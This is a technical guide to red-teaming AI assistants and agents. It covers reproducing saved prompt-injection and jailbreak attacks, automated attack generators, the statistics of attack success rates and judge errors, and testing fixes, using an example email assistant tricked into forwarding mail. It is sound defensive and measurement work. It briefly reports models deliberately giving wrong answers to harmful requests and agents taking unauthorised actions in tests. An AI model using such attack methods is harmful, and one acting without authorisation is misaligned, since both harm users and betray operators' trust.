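A simulation lets a tester make hundreds of attempts without cancelling real orders, but the saved attack still has to work on the live system. The simulation of Vendy closely matched the real agent, which probably helped the attacks work on it. A tester with a less accurate simulation should expect more attacks to fail on the live system. The test also shows only that each goal was achievable, and OpenAI would have had to send the same attack repeatedly to estimate its replay rate on the live machine.

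GPT-Red achieved more attack goals than human testers in one set of scenarios, and OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, long conversations and attacks hidden in images, so if it finds no weakness in those areas, that is weaker evidence that none exists.

### Reproducing the attack and reproducing the search

When a generator succeeds, the tester has a saved attack and the search that found it, and another person can reproduce either one without the other.

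Once an attack is saved, it no longer depends on the generator. The tester holds the exact input, the target's configuration, and the judge constant, then measures the replay rate as for an attack written by hand. This gives an engineer the evidence needed for a repair.

The search matters when the claim is about the generator or about the target's general resistance, for example that an attacker achieves 30 of 50 goals within 20 queries each. To check that claim, someone has to start again without the saved attacks. The tester therefore also logs how the search ran:

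- **Attacker version.** This includes the model, its instructions and its temperature, or the exact saved weights of a trained attacker. It also includes the version of the tool that ran it.
- **Seeds.** These fix the random choices in the generator's own code, and the attacker's sampling too if it runs on the tester's server.
- **Query budget.** The tester counts every call to the target, including trial runs and failures, and notes what the attacker could see after each call.
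- **Stopping rule.** A search may stop at the first success, after a fixed number of attempts, or when an attack has succeeded in several replays.

Stopping at the first success takes fewer queries than requiring three successes in five replays, but it often saves an attack that worked by luck. Attacks that pass the stricter rule are more likely to work when an engineer tries them. Under either rule, restarts of an unsuccessful search count towards the budget, because otherwise a search that worked on its fifth attempt would appear to have worked on its first.

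The search log should also record the judge, because its verdicts affect the next attempt or determine when the search stops. By default, the detector for garak's Agent Breaker uses gpt-oss-120b with a confidence cutoff of 0.7. A tester can change both, and a different cutoff may change how many of the same attempts count as successes. The order of the goals can matter too. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red worked through ten tasks, used lessons from one on another and chose which to attack next.

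A search rarely repeats exactly, even with a complete log. If one reply from a hosted target differs by a few words, the attacker writes a different revision, and the two searches increasingly diverge. Repeating the whole search several times and comparing the results is more realistic. If three searches achieve 31, 28 and 33 of 50 goals, the generator's success rate is fairly stable, even if no attack appears in more than one search. In the ten-task test, OpenAI ran each attacker three times from independent starts and reported the range.

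Trained attackers add another source of randomness, because training the same way twice can produce attackers of very different strength. Beutel and colleagues trained three attackers with each method. One method, which rewards an attacker for differing from its earlier attacks, had an average success rate of 69 percent with a spread of plus or minus 42 points. Others can use saved weights to check what one attacker does, but they need to train several attackers to check the training method.

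Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat GPT-Red's search, because the company keeps the model private. OpenAI says it deliberately trained GPT-Red in malicious skills and withholds the model to keep those skills from real attackers, which is a sensible reason. Outsiders can replay the attacks OpenAI published, if the old targets remain available, and can train another attacker from the description of the method, but neither would confirm the success rates OpenAI reports for GPT-Red.

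Training a substitute for GPT-Red would be hard. In The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's creators, says it is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do". For developers who want to test their own products, OpenAI's *Red teaming* recommends Promptfoo, an open-source tool. OpenAI could let outside testers submit new targets and attack goals to GPT-Red and see the complete logs, which would allow some checking without releasing the weights.

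### Rebuilding published attacks

A published generator may be available only as a description, or as code that works with one set of models and one judge. Fang and colleagues' Jailbreak Foundry uses planning, coding and auditing agents to rebuild such attacks so that they run in a common harness. The auditing agent compares the program with the plan line by line and requests corrections. The agents rebuilt 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each.

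The copies' ASRs were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but this average makes the copies look more accurate than they were because overshoots and undershoots cancel. The average absolute difference was 5.7 points, and individual differences ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above.

The procedure also pushed the average upwards. If a copy fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, another agent looked for mistakes and tried to fix them, but no agent did this for copies that were too strong. For the six attacks with the largest initial shortfalls, this extra pass reduced the average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without it, the average for all 30 attacks would have been one or two points below the published rates.

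Differences between the copy and the original can also make an attack stronger. The largest overshoot, 20 points, came from the SATA-MLM attack, and Fang and colleagues attribute it partly to better handling of retries. Such a copy may be useful to a tester who wants a strong attack, but it improves on the published method rather than reproducing it faithfully.

Part of the typical gap could be chance. If a test has 50 attack goals, each with an 85 percent chance of success, two runs of the same attack will differ by about 5.7 percentage points on average. Chance is a much less convincing explanation for a gap of 20 points.

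Details missing from a paper matter more for some attacks than for others. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks with and without the original code. The average attack success rate was 66.5 percent from the paper alone and 86.3 percent with the code, compared with a published average of 77.0 percent. For one complicated attack, the code raised the success rate by 48.6 percentage points. Researchers who want others to reproduce a search should therefore publish the code with its default settings, because a written description may leave out much of what makes the search work.

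### Matching the generator to the purpose

A tester can combine these methods, for instance by using a prompted attacker to find a new weakness and adding the saved attacks to a fixed library.

| Purpose | Suitable generator | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Look for known weaknesses in each release | Fixed probe library, such as garak's standard probes | The library contains several kinds of attack, and the version and number of runs are the same as before |
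| Find new weaknesses in a hosted product or agent | Prompted attacker, such as TAP in PyRIT or garak's Agent Breaker | The attacker did not refuse or drift from the goal, and each success works again in fresh runs |
| Find the limits of an open-weight model | Gradient search, such as GCG | The full replies meet the attack goal |
| Search a hosted model without using an attacker model | Random or genetic search | The log counts every attempt, and repeated undisguised requests do not work as well |
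| Compare models on published attacks | Rebuilt attacks in one harness, as in Jailbreak Foundry | Each copy's own difference from the published rate is small enough for the comparison |
| Produce thousands of attacks for training or large tests | Attacker trained by reinforcement learning against several defenders | The attacks are valid, vary in style and work on models outside the training |

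## Measuring how often an attack succeeds

Suppose an attack generator makes 20 attempts at each of 50 attack goals against the email assistant. Of the 1,000 attempts, 60 succeed, and they achieve 15 of the 50 goals. The tester could truthfully report an attack success rate (ASR) of 6 percent, the share of attempts that succeeded, or of 30 percent, the share of goals achieved at least once. Either figure might differ in another batch of runs, and the judge may have misclassified some replies.

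### One attempt or many

One-shot ASR is the ASR when each attack goal gets a single attempt. Best-of-K ASR counts an attack goal as achieved if any of K attempts succeeds. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks) uses similar measures. Its attempt-level ASR is the share of all attempts that succeed, and its scenario-level ASR is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. With 200 attempts per scenario, scenario-level ASR is a best-of-200 ASR. Attempt-level ASR matches one-shot ASR only if later attempts are no better than the first, which may not be true for an attacker that learns from earlier attempts.

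For a single goal, a short formula connects the two. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all K fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, a 63 percent chance in 100 attempts, and a 98 percent chance in 392 attempts.

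*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison of two jailbreaks. Generation Exploitation had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, while GCG, which uses gradients to search for character strings to add to the request, had 0.31. The inventors of Generation Exploitation concluded that it was more effective. Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and draws 8 replies under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picks the most promising reply, and a judge then decides whether that reply is harmful. GCG ran for 500 steps on each request but got only one reply to its final string.

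So the 0.89 is in effect a best-of-392 ASR, while the 0.31 is a one-shot ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing them to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. They suggest a fairer test would count a GCG attack as successful if any of 392 strings from its search worked.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition alone raises the attack success rate (ASR). An earlier study had compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, with about 50 attempts per request, but had sent the undisguised requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best jailbreak in that study had an ASR of 0.88, many of the others scored below 0.6, and the undisguised requests scored 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 undisguised requests to that model 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, the best-of-50 ASR was 0.83.

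The judges differed, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 is approximate. A temperature of 2.0 also makes replies unusually varied, so the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary user would see. But it is strong evidence that a best-of-K figure for a new jailbreak means little without one for plain repetition, the same control that Nguyen and colleagues' experiment called for.

### Why a one-shot rate does not predict a best-of-K rate

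A test usually covers many attack goals, some much easier to achieve than others. Putting the average success rate into the formula then gives an answer that is too high. Suppose 100 goals each have a 5 percent chance of success per attempt. After 100 attempts at each, the attacker will have achieved about 99 of them. Now suppose ten goals have a 50 percent chance and the other ninety have none. The one-shot ASR is still 5 percent, but the best-of-100 ASR is only about 10 percent, because the attacker keeps succeeding at the same ten goals.

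With *n* goals, and a chance *p*ᵢ for goal *i*, the best-of-K ASR is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴷ]

If attempts are independent and K is greater than 1, this is lower than the result of putting the average *p* into the formula, unless every goal has the same chance of success.

Widely quoted success rates for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, are 4.7 percent after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63 percent after 100 (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*). If every attempt at every goal independently had a 4.7 percent chance of success, the rates would be about 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100.

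A simple mixture of goals comes close to the published rates. If half the goals had a 9 percent chance of success per attempt, another 15 percent had a 2 percent chance and the rest could not be achieved, the three rates would be 4.8, 33.3 and 63.0 percent. Other mixtures would fit too, so these rates are not enough to determine how many goals are impossible to achieve.

These three figures, for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, come from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, according to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5. VentureBeat wrongly described them as the results of adaptive attacks in coding environments. The security company Gray Swan built the benchmark from attacks that people had written in its contests. It picked attacks that had worked on several models and ran this fixed set against Opus 4.5 as the model used tools. A separate adaptive coding test used Shade, a Gray Swan attacker that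 refines its attacks. With extended thinking turned on, Shade succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 0.3 percent of single attempts and in 10.0 percent of cases when it had 200 attempts. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7 and 17.5 percent.

Newer models do much better on fixed attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports ASRs of 0.1 percent after one attempt, 0.7 percent after ten and 1.0 percent after fifteen on a newer Gray Swan benchmark of indirect prompt injections. These rates come from five successes in about 7,100 runs. The simple formula fits them well because, when *p* is tiny, the result is close to K × *p* whether or not the goals are alike. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly later model, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

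Fable 5.1 looks far weaker in the coding test with Shade. Of 8,000 attempts, 9.26 percent succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on those same scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on Fable 5.1. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive, since a real attacker rarely knows the target so well or gets 200 tries without anyone noticing. But an attacker trained against Fable 5.1 might do better.

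| Test | ASR per attempt | K | Best-of-K ASR if all goals were alike | Measured best-of-K ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, fixed attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, fixed attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, Shade | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10% |
| Opus 5, computer use, Shade | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |
| Fable 5.1, fixed attacks | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
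| Fable 5.1, coding, Shade | 9.26% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78% (31 of 40) |

A defence can also look better on one measure than on the other. When Anthropic switched on probes that inspect tool call results for injected instructions, the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 fell by more than three-quarters, to 2.05 percent, while the number of broken scenarios fell from 31 to 18. The probes removed most of the risk from an attacker with one try, but a persistent attacker could still break almost half of the scenarios.

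Best-of-K ASR can also rise while one-shot ASR stays about the same. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 sampling settings. One-shot ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, yet best-of-49 ASR climbed as the temperature rose. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and over 49 attempts a small chance per attempt makes at least one success likely.

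A tester who wants a best-of-K ASR should therefore measure it goal by goal. If the tester has run a saved attack *N* times for one goal and *c* of the runs succeeded, the chance that a random K of those runs include at least one success is

1 − C(*N* − *c*, K) / C(*N*, K)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 3 successes in 100 runs, the best-of-10 estimate for that goal is 27 percent. The tester then averages over the goals. This uses all the data, whereas checking only the first ten runs would throw most of it away. It doesn't work for an attacker that learns from its failures, because the order of the attempts matters. In that case the tester has to repeat the whole search.

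### How many runs are enough

An attack that works half the time has a 17 percent chance of succeeding at least seven times in ten runs, so seven successes in ten don't establish that the true success rate is 70 percent. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If testers computed a 95 percent interval for each of many batches of runs, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true rate.

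The Wilson interval suits success rates because it behaves sensibly with few runs and with rates near 0 or 100 percent. Let *p̂* be the observed rate in *n* independent runs. If the true rate is *p*, the observed rate typically strays from it by √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the standard error. The interval contains every *p* for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors. Solving for the two ends gives

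[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 14 in 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 21 in 30 | 70% | 52% to 83% |
| 70 in 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 12 in 40 (the canteen email) | 30% | 18% to 45% |

Seven successes in ten runs are therefore not enough to establish that an attack meets OpenAI's 50 percent rule for rewards, but 21 in 30 are. The runs must be fresh, because counting the one in which the tester discovered the attack would reintroduce selection bias.

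When an attack succeeds about half the time, about 100 runs give a margin of error of 10 percentage points either way, and halving that margin takes four times as many runs. Even 100 runs would be too few to detect the typical gap in success rate between a jailbreak rebuilt in Jailbreak Foundry and the published original.

An attack that fails 100 times in a row may still work occasionally. The highest success rate that would produce that result at least 5 percent of the time is about 3 percent, found by solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05. The Wilson interval, which allows for error in both directions, reaches 3.7 percent. In general, *n* failures and no successes still allow a rate of about 3/*n*, so a tester needs about 3,000 failures in a row to rule out an attack that works once in a thousand runs.

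### Ten runs of twenty prompts

The interval formulas assume independent runs. Runs of the same prompt tend to turn out alike, so ten runs of each of twenty prompts are not 200 independent tests of a class of attacks.

In the broad canteen test, 20 prompts were run ten times each, and 80 of the 200 runs succeeded. If every prompt works 40 percent of the time, the runs behave like 200 independent ones, and the interval is 33 to 47 percent. If eight prompts always work and twelve never do, repeating a prompt adds no information, so the test has in effect produced 8 successes in 20 runs, and the interval is 22 to 61 percent.

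Most cases fall somewhere between. Statisticians describe them with a number ρ (rho), the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if all prompts have the same success rate and 1 if each prompt always gives the same result. With *N* runs in total and *m* runs per prompt, the effective number of independent runs is

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the 200 runs are worth about 54 independent runs. Running each of the twenty prompts 100 times instead of ten would raise that only to 65, and more runs of the same prompts could never raise it past 67. Running 200 different prompts once each would give 200. A tester who wants to know about the whole class should therefore add new prompts rather than repeat old ones, provided the new prompts are not small rewordings of one another.

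Running the same prompts more times is still useful if the claim is only about those prompts. If eight of twenty prompts always work and the other twelve never do, the success rate on that set is 40 percent, with hardly any uncertainty. The wider interval applies when the tester treats the twenty prompts as a sample of what an attacker might send.

Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 is an extreme case of successes clustering by scenario. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all. With extended thinking on and the probes off, 15 attempts (0.54 percent) succeeded, all in the same scenario. A formula that treats attempts as independent would put the true success rate between 0.3 and 0.9 percent. But since attacks succeeded in only one of 14 scenarios, the share of similar scenarios that are vulnerable could be anywhere from about 1 to 31 percent. Without thinking, the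 success rate was 0.39 percent with the probes off and 0.43 percent with them on, a difference of one success that Anthropic does not treat as meaningful.

A tester can avoid estimating ρ by using the bootstrap. A program draws twenty prompts at random from the original twenty, allowing repeats, and includes all the runs of each prompt drawn. It computes the ASR, repeats the process several thousand times and reports the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results. Keeping runs of the same prompt together avoids counting them as independent evidence. With only a handful of prompts, the intervals still tend to be too narrow.

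### Allowing for the judge's mistakes

More runs don't help if the judge is wrong in a consistent direction. Let α be the true success rate, meaning the share of replies that really meet the success criterion. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. A fraction α of replies are real successes, of which the judge accepts a fraction TPR. The remaining 1 − α are failures, of which it accepts a fraction FPR. On average, then,

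observed ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Rearranging gives the true rate:

α = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and the observed attack success rate is 20 percent. The true success rate is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 17.6 percent.

That correction is small, but the same judge's errors distort the measured rate much more when successes are rare. If the true rate is 1 percent, the observed rate will be nearly 6 percent, and about 85 percent of the reported successes will be false. An observed rate below 5 percent would make the corrected rate negative, which suggests that chance has lowered the count or that the FPR is lower on this target than the tester thought.

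The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If the tester estimated the FPR from 5 mistakes in 100 hand-checked failures, its Wilson interval runs from 2 to 11 percent. As the FPR rises across that range, the corrected rate in the example falls from about 20 percent to 11 percent.

Another method is to have a person check a random sample of the attacks the judge marked as successes and another of those it marked as failures. Suppose 79 of 100 judged successes are real, and 2 of 100 judged failures were actually successes. With an observed ASR of 20 percent, the true rate is about 0.20 × 0.79 + 0.80 × 0.02, or 17.4 percent. Many testers check only the judged successes, so they miss the second term, which counts the successes the judge marked as failures.

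Both corrections apply to single attempts. In a best-of-K test, false positives accumulate over the K replies to each goal, as they do in any long search, so the tester should check the replies individually before combining them.

False positives can be far more common than 5 percent. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 replies in which a model deliberately gave a wrong answer to a harmful request instead of refusing. Five judging methods labelled 57 to 96 percent of these replies as successful jailbreaks. Their own method, which splits a reply into steps and checks each by web search, still accepted 42 percent. On three of four public benchmarks, it rejected 22 to 51 percent of the sampled replies previously counted as successes.

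Wu and colleagues did not check each of the 154 answers for errors, so some may have been more useful than intended. Their standard is also strict because it requires a reply that someone could follow to cause harm. A company that wants its model to refuse outright would reasonably count any answer, even a wrong one, as a failure. The judge's error rates therefore depend on the success criterion and can't be determined until the tester has written it down.

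A judge's mistakes distort a comparison most when they differ between targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true success rate of 50 percent, and a judge that labels 80 percent of each system's replies correctly. The judge reports a success rate of 46 percent for the first system and 60 percent for the second. These figures imply a true positive rate of 76 percent and a false positive rate of 16 percent on the first system, compared with 90 percent and 30 percent on the second. The second system looks more dangerous only because the judge is more likely to label its replies harmful.

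This happens with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe reply for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a model that appears to comply but gives useless instructions would also have a higher observed ASR than one that refuses, even if neither ever gave real help. The attack method can matter too, because strings of nonsense characters may make a target ramble, and common judges sometimes accept rambling as compliance.

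*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful aims. A panel of five judge models rechecked every apparent success, and at least four had to agree. This should remove many false positives, though not as many as five independent judges would, because language models often share blind spots. The recheck cannot recover successes that the initial judge missed. Using the same panel for all three models is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee the same error rates on each.

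For some attack goals, the tester can avoid the problem by using a program to check whether the attack worked. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser, a smaller Claude model graded the attacks. Anthropic says this grader missed almost no successful attacks but sometimes counted failed ones as successes, so its TPR was close to 1 and the observed ASR was, if anything, too high. By July 2026, Anthropic was using a program inside the test environment to check whether each injection had worked, much as a tester can check the log to see whether the email assistant forwarded the menu.

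### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a fair comparison. The first is "conceptual coherence", which means the two ASRs must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. Comparing best-of-392 with one-shot fails this condition, and extra runs would not fix it. The second is "measurement validity", which means each ASR must be a sound measurement of the quantity it stands for. The judge with different error rates on two systems fails this second condition, even though the quantities are comparable.

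To meet the first condition, they recommend that testers write down a threat model that states what counts as success, the range of goals an attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and resources. For the email assistant, success might mean any forwarding of mail that the user did not request, the goals might cover a stated mix of harmless and sensitive messages, and the attacker might be an outsider who can send ten emails but cannot see the replies. A second assistant's ASR is comparable if it is measured under the same threat model.

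The test prompts must match the stated goals. The 160 "harmful" requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused included questions about how to do well on adult dating apps. They judged that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering one of the ten requests about political activities and clearly allowed answering two, and that the other seven were borderline. The study that introduced the requests reported its highest success rate in that category, over 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards. A model that answers harmless questions would get the same score. The 0.83 success rate for plain repetition has the same flaw, but it is still a fair baseline for jailbreaks tested on the same requests.

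Even one developer's figures for the same model may not be comparable. On Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, Anthropic reported a best-of-15 ASR of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 in July 2026 and 4.8 percent in September. Between the two reports, Gray Swan enlarged the benchmark from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Anthropic began testing with classifiers that pass some requests to an older model. The harder benchmark is the more likely cause of the increase, because Anthropic found that this rerouting did not make its models less robust. In the September test, Opus 5's ASR was nearly five times Fable 5.1's 1.0 percent, but using Opus 5's July figure would make it look only twice as high.

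Comparisons between developers are weaker still. In the September test, the most resistant model not made by Anthropic, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a best-of-15 ASR of 9.2 percent, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent. Anthropic says it tested its own models without their specific protections against prompt injection, while rival services may have had extra safeguards. It also left out models that contestants had attacked directly, since attacks work better on the model they were tailored to. These choices make the comparison fairer, and the gaps are large, but it is still unclear how much of each gap comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

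Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rate (ASR) ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. They had to run new experiments because the saved results of earlier experiments weren't detailed enough. If testers record every attempt, with its goal, reply and verdict, others can compute whichever ASR they need.

Some red teaming doesn't require a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt work that serves as an "existence proof", which aims to find examples of bad behaviour or problems nobody had thought of. For instance, one password leak that a person has confirmed in the log is enough to show that a system can leak passwords. But a claim that a new version leaks passwords less often requires comparable rates for both versions.

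## Fixing the problem and checking the fix

An engineer who can reproduce the canteen email attack still has to decide where to stop it. They could reword the system prompt, train a filter on such emails, restrict the forwarding tool, change the code that carries out tool requests, or retrain the model. Any of these fixes will probably lower the success rate of the saved email, but they differ in how long they take, which other attacks they stop and what they break.

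### Where to intervene

The times below are rough and depend on the organisation.

| Place | Time needed | Coverage | Side effects | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Hours | Cases the model recognises as falling under the rule, most of the time | The model may refuse or query legitimate requests | The system prompt ignores the situation, and adding a rule also weakens variants the engineer has not seen |
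| Filter | Days to weeks | Text that resembles the filter's examples | Some legitimate mail gets blocked | The attacks share a feature that legitimate mail rarely has, or the log shows that the filter never ran |
| Tool permissions | Hours to days | Every attack that needs the forbidden action, in any wording | Users lose that action too | The user's task never needs the harmful action |
| Application code | Days to weeks | Every attack that passes through the changed step | Extra confirmation questions, which users may approve without reading | The failure recurs when the engineer feeds the recorded tool request to the software without running the model |
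| Retraining | Weeks to months | Potentially many wordings and products | Unrelated behaviour may change | The failure recurs across wordings, system prompts and products |

In the canteen email case, the fault already appeared from the log to be in the software, which forwards mail without asking the user. Asking the user to confirm, or allowing only approved recipients, would stop the forwarding however a stranger words the request. A stranger could still get a false sentence into the summary, because the model doesn't need a tool to write one. Restricting tools also would not have helped when OLMo described laws that do not exist, because the harm was in the text.

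New instructions are the quickest repair, but their effect depends on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces, where ambiguous requests and complex permissions could lead an agent to take actions its user had not authorised. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction that lists when the agent must ask first. The policy cut the rate of bad outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which already made few such mistakes. Unauthorised messages to outsiders, the closest match to the canteen email, fell from 12.9 to 8.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these tests relied on confusing situations, they are weaker evidence of how well the policy works against an attacker who keeps looking for a way round it.

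The programmer Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an agent to try to make it reveal a secret. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with written rules against obeying emails, and all 6,000 attempts failed. The result does not show how much the rules contributed and how much the model did. Willison credits the training that AI companies now do to make models resist such attacks.

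Filters tend to work better against casual attackers than against persistent ones. VentureBeat reports that in a test from a February 2026 Anthropic system card, an attacker allowed 200 attempts broke through 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

A developer can also start with a quick repair and follow it with a slower one. For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI strengthened its defences against cyber abuse mainly outside the model, partly by adding classifiers that read the model's internal activity. For GPT-6 Astra, two months later, OpenAI did more to make the model itself resistant. The email assistant's developer could block forwarding to unknown addresses on the day of the report, then spend the next month adding a confirmation step.

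### What goes into the regression suite

After the repair, the developer adds the saved attack to the regression suite, a set of test cases to rerun whenever the system changes. The suite for the email assistant would contain the stripped-down canteen email and the variants that worked. It also needs legitimate requests, such as a user asking the assistant to forward the menu. Without those, an update that broke the forwarding tool would get a perfect score, because every attack would fail.

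The tester should withhold some variants of the attack from the engineer who writes the fix. If the fix stops the variants the engineer saw but not the others, it is too narrow.

Test suites grow, and many old cases stop being informative. When testing GPT-5.2 on a public set of jailbreak prompts, OpenAI removed the examples that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. This makes differences between models easier to see, but the shortened test cannot detect an old failure that returns on the removed examples. Running those examples a few times a year is an easy precaution.

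### Runs and pass thresholds

The number of runs a test case needs depends on how often the attack would work if the problem returned. For an attack with success rate *p*, about 3/*p* runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. The canteen email, which works 30 percent of the time, needs ten runs, and an attack that works 5 percent of the time needs 60. A test of the confirmation step that does not involve the model has to pass only once.

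Changing the instructions, filter or model rarely reduces an attack's success rate to zero, so a rule that allows no successes is usually too strict. If the attack still succeeds 5 percent of the time, and the team has accepted that rate, the assistant would fail such a rule in more than 99 percent of 100-run tests.

The team can instead choose one attack success rate it accepts and a higher one it wants to catch, then set the threshold between them. Suppose it accepts 5 percent and wants to catch 15 percent. It runs the case 100 times and blocks the release if the attack succeeds at least ten times. This rule wrongly blocks a system at 5 percent in 2.8 percent of tests and misses a system at 15 percent in 5.5 percent of tests. With only 20 runs and a threshold of three successes, false alarms rise to 7.5 percent and misses to 40 percent.

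A team has to judge what rate of successful attacks is acceptable, since it can't be determined statistically. The team might tolerate a menu being forwarded in 5 percent of attacks, but probably not a password being leaked that often. For the password, changing permissions or code to make the leak impossible is better than setting a threshold.

### False alarms

A large suite raises false alarms by chance. If each of 50 cases has a 2.8 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one fails is 76 percent even when nothing has got worse. Rerunning each failed case with a new batch, and blocking the release only if it fails again, cuts that chance to about 4 percent. But the suite then misses a real rise to 15 percent in about 11 percent of tests instead of 5.5 percent.

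Other false alarms come from the judge. GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than its predecessor on the jailbreak test described above. OpenAI found that grading errors explained some of the failures, but the rest appeared to reflect a real decline on requests about illicit activity. A team that blamed the whole drop on grading errors would have missed this possible decline.

According to *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's report on its August 2026 update, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable replies 90.1 percent of the time in simulated conversations about self-harm, down from 96.7 percent for the model it replaced. The drop was statistically significant, but experiments with real users found no increase in bad replies. The discrepancy remained unexplained. The simulation may have exaggerated the problem, or the experiments may have been too small to detect it. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep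 monitoring.

The judge's mistakes also add up when a test allows many attempts, and OpenAI expects its scores to vary more as the number of attempts grows. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* recommends first running the prompts without any attack to catch a faulty judge or a poor choice of prompts.

### When to run the suite

The full suite should run before each release and after any change to the model, system prompt, filter, tools or judge. Other code changes need only a small, quick subset of the tests. If another company hosts the model, the suite should also run on a schedule, because the provider may change the model without notice.

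OpenAI says it reproduces jailbreaks reported for GPT-5.6, mitigates them and tests again. It also says it keeps automated red teaming running while the model is in use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes rerunning jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and running new attacks with the company's latest automated attackers. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance decline in both GPT-6.2 models and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse.

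### An invented example of a misleading fix

In an invented example, the developer of the email assistant trains a filter on the tester's saved emails. The saved attacks succeeded in 40 of 100 runs before the fix and 5 of 100 after it. On that evidence, the fix has removed seven-eighths of the problem.

The tester then runs the attack generator again, against the repaired assistant, and tries the new emails 100 times in fresh sessions. They succeed 30 times. The tester had also measured how often newly generated attacks succeeded against the old version, using the same generator and number of attempts.

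| Test | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Saved attacks | 40 in 100 | 5 in 100 |
| Newly generated attacks | 40 in 100 | 30 in 100 |
| Legitimate forwarding requests carried out | 98 in 100 | 91 in 100 |

An attacker who resends last month's emails will now usually fail, but one who writes new emails will succeed at about six times the rate in the first row. The fall from 40 to 30 is small enough to be chance, so the filter may have done nothing against new attacks. It has probably also blocked some legitimate requests.

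The success rate of new attacks before the fix matters as much as the rate after it. If newly generated attacks had succeeded 80 times in 100 on the old version, 30 successes in 100 on the fixed version would be a large improvement, though still a high rate. If they had succeeded 30 times in 100 on the old version, the fix would have had no visible effect on them.

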